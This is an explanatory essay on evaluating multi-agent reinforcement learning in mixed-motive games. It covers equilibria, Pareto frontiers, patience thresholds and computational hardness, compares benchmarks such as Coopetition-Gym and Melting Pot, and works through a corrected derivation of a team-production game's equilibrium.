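# Benchmarking Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Mixed-Motive Games: Known Equilibria versus Game Engines

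## Games of partly shared interest and what it means to solve one

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers compare learning algorithms on benchmarks, which are fixed test environments with an agreed scoring method. Many of the situations of interest are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Some benchmarks for these are stylised games, small enough that a researcher can derive how self-interested players would behave and how well they could do together. Others run on grid worlds or video-game simulators, which are closer to real interaction, but nobody has worked out these answers for them. How to interpret a test result depends a good deal on whether the answers are known, and therefore on what it takes to solve a game.

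### Learning alongside other learners

In single-agent reinforcement learning, the agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a numerical reward. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions from what it has observed, so that it collects more reward over time. Evaluation is simple because, as Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) point out in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, one solution is better than another if it earns a higher cumulative reward.

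Several agents make the picture more complicated, because the next state and every agent's reward now depend on what all of them do. The usual model is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It has the following parts:

- a set of players and a set of states;
- a set of actions for each player, from which all players usually choose at the same moment, so that their choices form a joint action;
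- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for a given state and joint action;
- a reward function for each player, which depends on the state and the joint action.

In many versions a player sees only part of the state. Each player tries to maximise its expected return, the sum of its rewards with later ones discounted:

r(0) + γ r(1) + γ² r(2) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and measures patience. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps in the future has a present value of about 0.35.

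The reward functions determine what kind of game it is. In *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*, Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) distinguish cooperative games, where all agents share one reward, from competitive games, where the rewards sum to zero, and mixed-motive games, where each agent has its own reward and reasons both to cooperate and to compete. *Mixed Motive Settings*, from the Cooperative AI Foundation's online curriculum, includes the example of people who fish from the same lake to feed their families. If this is modeled as a Markov game, the state is the stock of fish, an action is the size of a catch, the transition function describes how the stock regrows, and a player's reward is what it lands. The game is mixed-motive because all the players want the stock to last but each would also like a larger share of it.

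In *Coopetition-Gym v1*, a benchmark of twenty mixed-motive environments, Pant and Yu (2026) observe that a purely cooperative game reduces to finding the best joint policy and a purely competitive one to planning for the worst an opponent can do. A mixed-motive game reduces to neither, because the group has no single number to maximise and each player's best policy depends on the policies of the others.

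Those policies also change during training. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, an agent whose opponent always plays rock should always play paper. That policy loses once the opponent learns to play scissors, even though the rules have not changed. Maisonhaute and colleagues describe this as the moving-target problem, in which the environment appears to shift from the point of view of one learner.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma as a worked case

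A single matrix game, which is a Markov game with only one state, can illustrate most of the concepts needed to judge such agents. The Prisoner's Dilemma below uses the payoffs from one of the test environments in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021). The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
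|---|---|---|
| Row player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Row player defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

These four numbers have a simple structure. Each player starts from 1, and cooperating costs a player 1 and brings the other player 3. If the row player cooperates with probability p and the column player with probability q, the row player's expected payoff is therefore

1 + 3q − p.

The partner's conduct affects a player's score three times as much as the player's own, which makes scores in such games hard to interpret. Two agents that have learned opposite policies can both average 3. One always cooperates, as does its partner (p = q = 1), while the other never cooperates but has a partner that does so two-thirds of the time (p = 0, q = 2/3). If the first agent is instead paired with a partner that always defects, its average drops from 3 to 0, although its policy is unchanged.

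To say more than the score does, game theory starts from the best response, the policy that earns a player the most given the policies of the others. In this matrix, defecting earns 1 + 3q and cooperating earns 3q, so defection is better by exactly 1 whatever the partner does. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Equivalently, every player's deviation gain, the most it could add to its return by changing its policy while the others keep theirs, is zero. Going through the cells:

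- if both cooperate, each could gain 1 by switching to defection;
- if one cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator could gain 1;
- if both defect, neither can gain anything.

Randomizing does not help, because a player that cooperates with probability p has an expected payoff p lower than if it always defected. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium when the game is played once.

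An equilibrium is stable, but it isn't necessarily a good outcome. Two other reference points, the joint optimum and the Pareto frontier, help judge that. The joint optimum is the outcome with the largest total payoff. Here it is mutual cooperation, which totals 6, compared with 4 when one player exploits the other and 2 under mutual defection. The Pareto frontier contains the outcomes in which no player can be made better off without making another worse off. Mutual cooperation is on it, and so are both cells in which one player exploits the other, because any other outcome would give the exploiter less than 4. If players can randomise, the frontier also includes the points on the straight lines from (0, 4) to (3, 3) and from (3, 3) to (4, 0). Mutual defection, the equilibrium, is the only cell not on the frontier.

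Maisonhaute and colleagues list Pareto optimality as a type of equilibrium, alongside Nash equilibrium. This can be confusing because none of the three Pareto-optimal cells in this matrix is stable in a single round, so agents that reach the Pareto frontier may soon leave it.

In a social dilemma, each player gains by not cooperating, but all do better if all cooperate. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes cooperation in such games as "globally optimal, but locally unstable". *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) gives a test for two-player matrix games based on four payoffs. R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P is the punishment for mutual defection, T is the temptation payoff for a lone defector, and S is the "sucker" payoff for a lone cooperator. The test requires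 R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and at least one of greed (T > R) and fear (P > S). All five inequalities hold when R = 3, P = 1, T = 4 and S = 0.

The word "either" makes this test broader than the definition above. It admits the Stag Hunt, in which mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium and a player defects only out of fear that its partner will. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* also uses a broader criterion, classifying a Markov game as a social dilemma whenever its price of anarchy exceeds 1. The price of anarchy is usually the best achievable total payoff divided by the total at the worst equilibrium, which is 6/2 = 3 for the matrix above. A game can therefore meet this criterion even if it also has a good, stable equilibrium. Researchers who report that agents "overcame a social dilemma" may have given those agents different problems, depending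 on which definition they used.

### When cooperation can last

Cooperation is stable if no player gains by abandoning it, given how the others would respond. In a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the other player has no chance to respond, so cooperation is not stable. Repeating the game can make it stable by allowing players to respond in later rounds.

Suppose the two players meet round after round without end, and each sees what the other did. Consider a policy of permanent retaliation, which game theorists call grim trigger: cooperate until somebody defects, and from then on defect in every round. If both players follow it, each receives 3 per round, with a discounted value of

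3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3/(1 − γ).

A player who breaks off receives 4 at once. The partner then defects for good, the best reply to which is to defect as well, and this yields 1 in every later round:

4 + γ + γ² + … = 4 + γ/(1 − γ).

Cooperation holds if the first value is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − γ) gives 3 ≥ 4 − 3γ, and hence

γ ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1/3.

The numerator is what a player gains by defecting once. The denominator is the temptation payoff minus the payoff of mutual defection. At γ = 0.2, continuing to cooperate is worth 3.75 and defecting is worth 4.25, so cooperation fails. At γ = 0.9, the values are 30 and 13, so cooperation holds. Each round begins an identical endless game, so the comparison never changes, and a player who would not defect today has no reason to plan on defecting later.

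The threat is credible because once both players are defecting, neither gains by stopping, so retaliating is in a player's own interest. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, credit James Friedman with the general result, which covers any outcome that is better for every player than some one-shot equilibrium. No harsher threat exists in this matrix, since a player who always defects gets at least 1 per round whatever the partner does. Players less patient than 1/3 therefore cannot keep up mutual cooperation by any means. The threshold depends on the payoffs. In one of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples it is 1/2, and below that constant defection is the only equilibrium.

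The threshold is easy to misapply to trained agents because it is defined per round, while their discount factor is defined per time step. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues trained their agents with a default γ of 0.99 per step. Even with that high value, if two agents met only once every 110 steps, the discount from one meeting to the next would be 0.99^110, or about 0.33, just below the matrix game's threshold.

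Retaliation cannot sustain cooperation when both players know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both players defect there. Defecting in the round before then has no later consequences either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin note that constant defection is the only equilibrium in this case. An uncertain ending avoids the problem. If the game continues after each round with probability γ, players who do not otherwise discount future payoffs face the same sums as above, and the threshold is again 1/3.

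If players are patient enough to meet the threshold, cooperation can be an equilibrium, but constant defection remains one too, since a player whose partner always defects can do no better than defect. The price of anarchy therefore stays at 3 however patient the players are, because it is calculated from the worst equilibrium. The folk theorem generalises the point. If the players are patient enough, every feasible combination of average payoffs that gives each player more than the others can hold that player down to is the result of some Nash equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game. In the matrix above, that covers any feasible pair in which both averages exceed 1, such as 3 and 3, 2 and 2, or 3.5 and 1.5. Determining which of these the players will reach is a separate problem, called equilibrium selection.

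Experiments with people suggest that the theoretical condition has some predictive value. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from experiments on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and found cooperation more likely where it can be an equilibrium. This result concerns how often people cooperate, and it doesn't establish what a given learning algorithm will do on either side of the threshold.

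### Solved by formula, solved by computer, or not solved

The Prisoner's Dilemma is unusually convenient because its solutions can be written down. Benchmarks differ in how far this is true of them, and descriptions of them tend to conflate three cases.

A closed-form solution is an explicit formula in the parameters of the game. One example is the patience threshold, which is (T − R)/(T − P) in the letters used earlier. If a researcher raises the temptation payoff from 4 to 5, the formula gives the new threshold, 2/4 = 1/2, and shows why it rose. Such a formula gives predictions for a whole family of games, including versions that nobody has simulated.

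Other games have no such known formula but are small enough for a computer to solve. Each computation gives a set of policies for one choice of parameters and must be repeated for any other choice. The solution is also approximate, often an ε-Nash equilibrium, which Maisonhaute and colleagues define as one where no player could gain more than a small amount ε by deviating. How small ε has to be depends on the stakes. In a single round of the matrix above, each player must defect at least 99% of the time when ε = 0.01, but when ε = 1, every pair of policies qualifies, including mutual cooperation. Finding one equilibrium also doesn't rule out others.

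In the remaining case the solution is unknown. Gathering, one of the two games that Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues introduced, is a grid world in which two players collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other player. Each player has eight actions, so there are 64 joint actions per step. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and a policy has to choose an action for any image the player may see. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues note that this sequential structure makes equilibria harder to compute than in matrix games. Pant and Yu observe that when benchmarks generate their tasks procedurally or inherit them from a game engine, it is hard to establish analytically their equilibria, their Pareto frontier and whether stable cooperation exists.

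John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. Rock-Paper-Scissors shows why randomising must be allowed, since its only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with equal probability. Gathering has two players and a limited number of steps, so it presumably has equilibria too. Because nobody knows what they are, we can't measure how far a trained pair of agents is from one.

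A game can have a formula for its payoffs without having one for its equilibrium. Pant and Yu state that all twenty of their environments have a "closed-form payoff structure", but claim only that the equilibria are "closed-form or numerically tractable". A payoff formula is easy to write. Gathering gives one point per apple and nothing for using the beam, but this rule brings a researcher no closer to the equilibrium. The Prisoner's Dilemma matrix in Melting Pot is also fully explicit, but eight players roam a map and gather tokens before they meet, so solving the one-shot matrix game does not solve the larger game.

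One group of environments in Coopetition-Gym shows why a game can be hard to solve even when every term in its payoffs has an explicit formula. A player's utility includes a bonus or penalty that depends on how its partner's current action compares with the partner's average over the previous five steps. Each action also enters the averages for the next five steps, and so changes how the partner will value the player's later actions. To find its best response, a player has to weigh all of these effects together, against a partner who is doing the same.

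A game can also be only partly solved. A researcher may have a formula for the one-shot equilibrium and a numerical estimate of the joint optimum, but no list of the equilibria of the repeated game. A claim that a benchmark has "known solutions" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which solutions are known, for which version of the game, and whether they come from a formula or a solver.

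## Choosing the kind of game for the claim to be tested

The claim being tested determines which solutions an evaluator needs to know. An evaluator who wants to show that an algorithm finds equilibria needs a way to recognise one. Showing that the algorithm gets along with unfamiliar agents requires agents it did not train with, but the evaluator doesn't need to know any equilibrium.

Researchers can choose from roughly six kinds of game. Matrix games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma have no changing state. In continuous economic games, each player chooses an amount, such as how much effort to put into a team project. Solved dynamic games unfold over many steps but have known solutions. Small card games such as Kuhn poker, played with three cards and one round of betting, add hidden information. Grid worlds place the players on a map of squares, and game engines place them in a full video game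 such as StarCraft.

| Claim about the algorithm | What the evaluator must know | Games that can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| It converges to equilibrium | Each player's best response to the others' trained policies | Matrix games, continuous economic games, solved dynamic games, small card games |
| It cooperates beyond the non-cooperative equilibrium | The payoffs at that equilibrium and at the joint optimum | Continuous economic games and solved dynamic games; matrix games for a coarse test |
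| It picks the better of several equilibria | The equilibria that learners might reach, and their payoffs | Matrix games, some solved dynamic games |
| It copes with unfamiliar partners | How a set of partners absent from training behaves, and what a good response to them earns | Any kind; grid worlds offer the widest range of situations |
| It handles perception and long horizons | That simpler policies, such as ones that ignore what the agent sees, do badly | Grid worlds and game engines; solved dynamic games for long horizons alone |

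### What each claim requires

An evaluator can test for convergence without knowing the equilibrium in advance. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) notes that if the other players' policies are fixed and depend only on the current state, the remaining player faces an ordinary single-agent problem. An evaluator who can solve that problem exactly for every player can compute how much each player could gain by deviating. This is possible in small card games, but most of the standard ones are zero-sum, so they test whether a learning algorithm copes with hidden information, not whether it cooperates. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) notes that no learning procedure converges to a Nash equilibrium in every general-sum game, so a good result holds only for the games tested or for a class that shares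 their structure.

A matrix game can be misleading when testing the claim about cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. Suppose two agents have learned to defect but still pick a random action 10% of the time. Each then cooperates in 5% of rounds and averages a payoff of 1.1, slightly more than the equilibrium payoff of 1, although neither has learned to cooperate. The equilibrium is at the lowest possible level of cooperation, so every error looks like cooperation. A continuous game in which players contribute something even at equilibrium is more informative, because agents can contribute either more or less than the equilibrium amount.

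Testing which equilibrium an algorithm reaches requires a game with more than one known equilibrium. In one version of the Stag Hunt, two players earn 4 each if both hunt stag, a player who hunts hare always earns 3, and a lone stag hunter earns 0. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. Hunting stag has the higher expected payoff only if the partner hunts stag with a probability above 3/4, which makes hare the safer choice. Garrido-Merchán describes noisy independent learners as settling on the safer equilibrium rather than the one with the higher payoff. An evaluator who knew only the hare equilibrium would record perfect convergence and miss that the agents had given up a quarter of the available payoff.

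An evaluator can test how an agent performs with unfamiliar partners in any of these games, including a matrix game. The advantage of a small game is that the evaluator can calculate the highest payoff the agent could have earned with a given partner, instead of having to estimate it as in a grid world.

Claims about perception need a different kind of check. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a popular benchmark, a team of learning agents fights scripted opponents. *SMACv2* (2022) reports that a policy that knew only the time step won a substantial share of games in many SMAC scenarios. A high score in those scenarios is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm can act on what it sees, even though the engine produces rich observations.

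A single suite can contain several kinds of game, so an evaluator has to choose environment by environment. MOMAland, a collection for agents that each have several objectives, includes a one-shot game about choosing driving routes, a grid world with coloured items, and continuous-control tasks in which agents surround a target. *MOMALAND* (Felten, Ucak and colleagues, 2024) states that some of these challenges have no known solution concept. Researchers have yet to settle what would count as a solution to them, which is a more basic problem than not having computed an equilibrium.

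### The design of Coopetition-Gym

Pant and Yu designed Coopetition-Gym mainly around the mechanisms that make cooperation worthwhile or cause it to fail. "Coopetition" is a business-studies term for cooperating and competing at the same time. Samsung and Sony, for example, made display panels together while selling rival televisions.

In every environment, an agent's action is a single number, its level of cooperation, between zero and a fixed maximum. In the reference study, the games have two to six agents and last 40 to 200 steps. The twenty environments form four groups of five:

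- **Interdependence:** the payoff rules stay fixed throughout an episode. In one game, a supplier has already invested in a relationship and depends on a stronger buyer.
- **Trust:** each player's trust in the other changes with conduct, and defection erodes it at three times the rate at which cooperation builds it.
- **Collective action:** team members share what they produce, but each pays for its own effort.
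- **Reciprocity:** players respond to what their partners did over the last few steps.

The benchmark separates payoffs from the rewards used in training. A researcher can train each agent on its own payoff, on the group's average payoff, or on its own payoff plus a weighted share of the others'. The weights represent how much one party depends on another. In the Samsung–Sony environment, Sony's reward weights Samsung's payoff at 0.86, and Samsung's reward weights Sony's at 0.64.

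This choice can determine whether there is a dilemma at all. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if an agent gives its partner's payoff a weight d, cooperating changes its reward by

−1 + 3d.

When d exceeds 1/3, cooperation is therefore the better choice whatever the partner does. With the Samsung–Sony weights, mutual cooperation would be the equilibrium. An evaluator who wants to show that players cooperate more than they would at equilibrium has to fix the reward first.

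Four environments represent real business relationships. Analysts compared their simulated behaviour with the historical record on checklists of 55 or 60 points, and scores ranged from 82% to 98%. Pant and Yu call the environments existence proofs rather than representative samples, which seems right, since each follows only one historical case.

Pant and Yu also compare their benchmark, Coopetition-Gym, with Melting Pot, PettingZoo, OpenSpiel, SMAC and others on four properties: continuous actions, adjustable sharing of rewards, reference policies from game theory, and validated case studies. Only Coopetition-Gym has all four, but these are the properties its designers set out to provide. The comparison doesn't cover unfamiliar partners or learning from images, and Melting Pot would do better on both. It also lists OpenSpiel as having game-theoretic reference policies, since that library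 includes tools for computing best responses. The comparison is therefore useful for choosing a benchmark to study cooperation under different reward rules, but much less useful for choosing one to test the last two claims in the table.

### How well the stated trade-off holds

According to Pant and Yu, using procedural generation or a game engine makes environments more realistic but their equilibria difficult to characterise, whereas Coopetition-Gym has known solutions but stylised scenarios. The broad contrast is fair, but the wording combines two different things and overstates how complete the solutions are.

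An engine is the software that runs a world's rules, such as movement and collisions. In procedural generation, a program draws new tasks, such as maps or starting positions, instead of a designer fixing each one. SMACv2 keeps the StarCraft engine and also generates its scenarios procedurally. Leibo and colleagues built Melting Pot's worlds on an engine, DMLab2D. Melting Pot's designers specified those worlds, and much of the variety in its tests comes from partners trained by reinforcement learning. Pant and Yu nevertheless give Melting Pot as their example of procedural generation, and SMAC and SMACv2 as examples of engines.

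A procedurally generated game can still be easy to solve. For example, a program could draw the temptation payoff T of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma at random between 3 and 6, leaving the other payoffs unchanged. The patience threshold would always be (T − 3)/(T − 1), so an evaluator could test an algorithm on games it had never seen and know the threshold for each. Large state spaces and complicated interactions are what make games hard to solve, and games built in engines tend to have both.

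The StarCraft examples also fit the trade-off poorly because all the agents on a team share one reward. In such a game, the best joint policy is an equilibrium, even though researchers may not know what that policy is, because any deviation that helped one agent would help them all.

Pant and Yu state that Coopetition-Gym's symmetric equilibria have closed forms in the interdependence and collective-action groups. The trust and reciprocity groups require numerical computation because the best response changes as trust or memory changes. Even for the interdependence group, the software finds its reference equilibrium by iterative best response, in which players repeatedly adjust to one another until none can gain by changing its action.

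Coopetition-Gym's *Environment Reference* is even less complete. Its equilibrium summary covers eighteen of the twenty environments and gives equilibria only for a single step, not for the whole game. Six entries give a definite level of cooperation, such as about 35 out of 100 in a trust game whose best outcome is 100. Others read "Conditional on γ", "Phase-specific" or "Validated". "Validated" refers to agreement with historical records, not to an equilibrium.

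### Why large games usually stay unsolved

One obstacle to computing equilibria is the size of the game. Ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma have 4^10, or about a million, possible sequences of actions. Gathering, with 64 joint actions at each of 1,000 steps, has about 10^1806. For two-player zero-sum games in which players remember what they have seen and done, algorithms can find an equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, but even that is impractical for a tree as large as Gathering's.

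Merging histories that lead to the same state reduces the work, but often not enough. A map with 30 places where an apple can be present or absent has over a billion arrangements of apples, even ignoring where the players stand. Adding players increases the work further. In Melting Pot's Prisoner's Dilemma, eight players each have at least six movement actions and a beam, so there are more than 5.7 million joint actions at every step. Garrido-Merchán observes that the exponential burden of adding agents usually appears, as it does here, in the size of the game's description.

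A Nash equilibrium can also be hard to compute even when the whole game fits in a table. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, efficiently solves two-player zero-sum matrix games. But finding a Nash equilibrium in general-sum matrix games, which include the mixed-motive ones, is PPAD-complete even with two players. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, and its complete problems are the hardest in the class. A polynomial-time algorithm for one of them would give polynomial-time algorithms for all of PPAD, but nobody has found one. This hardness concerns the worst case as games grow, so people can still solve a two-by-two matrix by hand.

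A coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker solution that is easy to compute in matrix games. A shared random signal gives each player a recommended action, and no player would gain by deciding in advance to ignore the recommendations. In Markov games, however, Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding even an approximate equilibrium of this kind is PPAD-hard if the recommendations must depend only on the current state. This holds even for two players who take turns.

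*The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem stays hard when only one player controls how the state changes and each player has only two actions. Both hardness results are unconditional if no player may gain by deviating from any starting state. If this requirement holds only on average over starting states, hardness at the same accuracy depends on an unproven conjecture.

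The problem becomes tractable if the recommendations may also depend on the time step, because a solver can then work backwards from the end. But the players still need the shared signal when they act, and agents trained separately usually don't have one, so the computed equilibrium may describe outcomes they cannot reach.

Some large games can still be solved. Farina and colleagues note that their problem becomes easy if the player who controls the state has no influence on rewards. Symmetry can also help. Pant and Yu's formula for free-riding in a team needs only one equation for any number of members because it treats them as identical. Designers of stylised benchmarks deliberately choose this kind of structure, but it limits which rules and roles they can add.

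### What richer environments offer

The best argument for grid worlds and engines is that many important claims aren't about equilibrium. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) warns that researchers can mistake agents' overfitting to one another's behaviour for progress. It therefore measures how well agents do with partners they have never met, using more than 50 environments and 250 test scenarios, most of them mixed-motive.

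In the Stag Hunt from the first version of Melting Pot, Leibo and colleagues found that two algorithms trained to maximise the group's reward did about as well in training as the versions trained on individual reward. With unfamiliar partners, the group-reward versions scored closer to random play. They had trained only with cooperators, and defectors could exploit them. An equilibrium test could easily have missed this, because the agents cooperated with their training partners and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the underlying Stag Hunt.

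Richer worlds also leave more for agents to discover. In Coopetition-Gym, agents cooperate by choosing a larger number, whereas in Melting Pot they aren't told the rules and have to work out what helps or harms others from a small image of their surroundings. Small changes to a map can also create new social problems. In one environment, players harvest apples that stop growing back if someone takes the last one in a patch. Two variants keep a similar harvesting problem but put the apples in rooms. In the first, one player can defend a room, which makes private control possible. In the second, defending a room takes two players, so control depends on a partnership. A stylised model could represent either arrangement, but its designer would have to write it into the payoffs or actions beforehand.

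Pant and Yu acknowledge limits of this kind in their benchmark. Its agents can cooperate less, but they have no separate action for sabotaging a rival or undercutting its price, so the benchmark cannot test whether an algorithm learns to do these things. Pant and Yu also caution that their findings do not directly extend to more complex action spaces.

The same richness makes failures harder to explain. In Melting Pot's Clean Up, players earn reward by harvesting berries, which grow poorly unless someone cleans a river. Only agents trained on the group's reward did significantly better than random. The others may have learned that they earn more reward by leaving the cleaning to someone else, or they may never have discovered that cleaning makes the berries grow. A small team game with a known equilibrium would help distinguish these explanations, because its agents only have to decide how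 much to contribute and don't have to discover how.

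## Deriving the solutions of a one-step game and checking them

Coopetition-Gym includes a team-production game that anyone can solve with a calculator. Four agents each choose an effort between 0 and 50. If A is their total effort, the team produces 25A^0.7. The agents share this output equally, and each pays 1 for every unit of its own effort. An agent that contributes a therefore earns

(25/4) A^0.7 − a = 6.25 A^0.7 − a.

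The exponent 0.7 makes returns diminish, so doubling the total effort raises output by only about 62%. Pant and Yu use the game as their baseline for free-riding, in which an agent saves its own effort and relies on that of the others. The one-step game with these payoffs has an exact solution, which differs from the one its designers published.

### The equilibria

Suppose an agent considers adding a little effort. Its share of the extra output, per unit of effort, is the derivative of 6.25A^0.7 with respect to A:

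0.7 × 6.25 × A^(−0.3) = 4.375 A^(−0.3).

This return is about 2.19 when the total is 10, 1.10 when it is 100 and 0.89 when it is 200. The cost is always 1. An agent therefore gains by adding effort while the return is above 1, and by cutting effort once it is below 1. At an equilibrium where nobody is up against a limit, the two are equal, which is known as the first-order condition:

4.375 A^(−0.3) = 1

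A = 4.375^(1/0.3) ≈ 137.0.

If the four agents contribute equally, each puts in 34.2. Each then receives 195.7 in output, or 161.4 after subtracting its effort.

The condition contains the total A but not the agent's own effort a, so it determines the team's total contribution but not how it is divided among the agents. An agent's best response is to make up the difference between 137 and what the others contribute, as far as the limits allow. If the others contribute 110, the best response is 27. If they contribute only 60, the difference is 77, but the agent can contribute at most 50, so its best response is 50. If they contribute 150, the best response is 0.

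Any four efforts between 0 and 50 that add up to 137 are therefore an equilibrium. One example is 50, 50, 37 and 0, where the two agents exerting 50 earn 145.7 each, the agent exerting 37 earns 158.7, and the agent exerting 0 earns 195.7. Two agents can supply at most 100, so at least three contribute in every equilibrium.

There are no other equilibria. If the total were below 137, at least one agent would be below its limit and would gain by adding effort. If it were above 137, at least one agent would be contributing something and would gain by cutting back. Allowing agents to randomise adds no equilibria either. Because of diminishing returns, a single effort level maximises an agent's expected payoff however the others randomise, so the agent prefers that level to any mixture.

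In the usual textbook free-riding game, the only equilibrium is that nobody contributes. In CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, for example, farmers decide whether to pay towards a shared irrigation project, and each makes more money by not paying, whatever the others do. In the team-production game, by contrast, the first units of effort raise the contributor's own net payoff, so even purely selfish agents do a fair amount of work and can err by doing either more or less than the equilibrium amount.

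### The joint optimum and the Pareto frontier

The team's total payoff is 25A^0.7 − A. One more unit of effort adds about 17.5A^(−0.3) to output and subtracts 1 from the payoff. The gain in output is still about 3.57 when everyone contributes 50, so the team does best when all four contribute the maximum, and each then earns 205.0. Without the limit, the optimal contribution would be about 3,480 each, so the designers' choice of 50 determines how much the agents can gain by cooperating.

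Full effort is not an equilibrium. If three agents contribute 50 each, they already supply more than 137, so the fourth does best by contributing nothing. It then earns 208.5, and the other three drop to 158.5.

| Outcome | Efforts | Total effort | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal equilibrium | 34.2 each | 137 | 161.4 each |
| An unequal equilibrium | 50, 50, 37, 0 | 137 | 145.7, 145.7, 158.7, 195.7 |
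| Joint optimum | 50 each | 200 | 205.0 each |
| Lone defector | 50, 50, 50, 0 | 150 | 158.5, 158.5, 158.5, 208.5 |

On the Pareto frontier, at most one agent contributes less than the limit of 50. Suppose two agents are below the limit and both add the same small amount of effort. Each gives up the effort it adds but receives a share of the output from both, worth at least 2 × 0.89 = 1.78 per unit of its own effort. All four agents gain, so the starting point was not on the frontier. If only one agent is below the limit, it would lose by adding effort, because the total is already at least 150. Reducing the total would lower the team's combined payoff and so leave at least one agent worse off.

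The frontier therefore consists of four curves that start at the joint optimum, one for each agent that might slack. Along each curve, one agent's effort falls from 50 to 0. This raises its payoff by only 3.5, from 205.0 to 208.5, and lowers the payoff of each of the others by 46.5, from 205.0 to 158.5.

None of the equilibria is on the frontier, since each has a total of only 137. All four agents earn more at the joint optimum than at any equilibrium. Even an agent that contributes nothing in equilibrium earns 195.7, less than the 205.0 it would earn if all four contributed the maximum.

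The dilemma is mild. The combined payoff is 820.1 at the optimum and 645.7 at every equilibrium, so the price of anarchy is about 1.27, compared with 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier. A designer could sharpen the dilemma by raising the contribution limit. If agents could contribute up to 200, each would still earn 161.4 at the equal equilibrium, but each agent's payoff at the joint optimum would rise from 205.0 to about 473.

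### How patient the agents must be

If the agents play the game repeatedly with no known last step, and see what the others contributed, retaliation can sustain full effort. Suppose all four contribute 50 until someone contributes less, and from then on play the equal equilibrium. The formula for the patience threshold is the same as in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma:

(208.5 − 205.0) / (208.5 − 161.4) ≈ 0.07.

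A defector gains 3.5 once and then loses 43.6 in every later step, so cooperation can be stable even among agents that care very little about the future.

Because the game has many equilibria, the group could punish a defector more harshly by moving to one in which the defector contributes 50 and each of the others contributes 29. The defector would then earn 145.7 per step, and the threshold would fall to about 0.055. The worst the others can do to an agent is to contribute nothing, and it can still earn 46.6 by contributing 50. Replacing 161.4 with 46.6 in the formula gives about 0.02, and no threat can sustain full effort among agents less patient than that. Between 0.02 and 0.055, full effort can be sustained only if the group can find more elaborate punishments that its members would be willing to carry out.

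Researchers normally train agents with discount factors far above all these figures, such as 0.99. If trained agents fail to cooperate in this game, impatience is therefore unlikely to be the cause. This makes the game a poor choice for studying how patience affects cooperation unless the experimenter raises the limit on effort. With a limit of 200, the first threshold rises to about 0.20.

### The error in the published equilibrium

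Pant and Yu give each agent's contribution in the equal equilibrium as

(ωβ / (nc))^(1/(1−β)),

where ω is productivity (25), β is the exponent (0.7), n is the number of agents (4) and c is the cost of a unit of effort (1). With these values, the expression is 4.375^(1/0.3), or 137. This is the team's total, not the contribution of one agent. The correct formula divides by the number of agents:

(1/n) × (ωβ / (nc))^(1/(1−β)).

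It applies whenever the result is within the limit on effort.

The arithmetic contains a second error. Pant and Yu state that the value is approximately 3.53, but their formula, even taken as written, gives 137, which exceeds the game's limit of 50 on an individual contribution.

A deviation test shows that 3.53 is not an equilibrium. If all four agents contribute 3.53, the total is 14.12 and each earns

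6.25 × 14.12^0.7 − 3.53 ≈ 36.35.

If one of them moves to 50 while the others stay where they are, the total becomes 60.59 and that agent earns

6.25 × 60.59^0.7 − 50 ≈ 60.55.

It gains 24.2, or two-thirds of its original payoff, by working harder. Selfish agents would not stay at 3.53.

The error makes the dilemma look much more severe than it is. Pant and Yu describe equilibrium effort as an order of magnitude below the social optimum, but the correct equilibrium effort is 34.2, which is 68% of the optimum. Full cooperation raises each agent's payoff by 27% over the correct equilibrium, whereas the published equilibrium implies that it would multiply the payoff by 5.6.

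The formula comes from an earlier report on teams and loyalty. Yu and Pant (2026), in *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, state it as a proposition about each member's effort. Later in the same report, they derive a member's best response, and for a member with no loyalty to the team it is

(ωβ / (nc))^(1/(1−β)) − (the others' total effort).

This version is correct and contradicts the proposition. If every member follows it, the team's efforts add up to the first term, so each member's effort can equal that term only if the team has one member.

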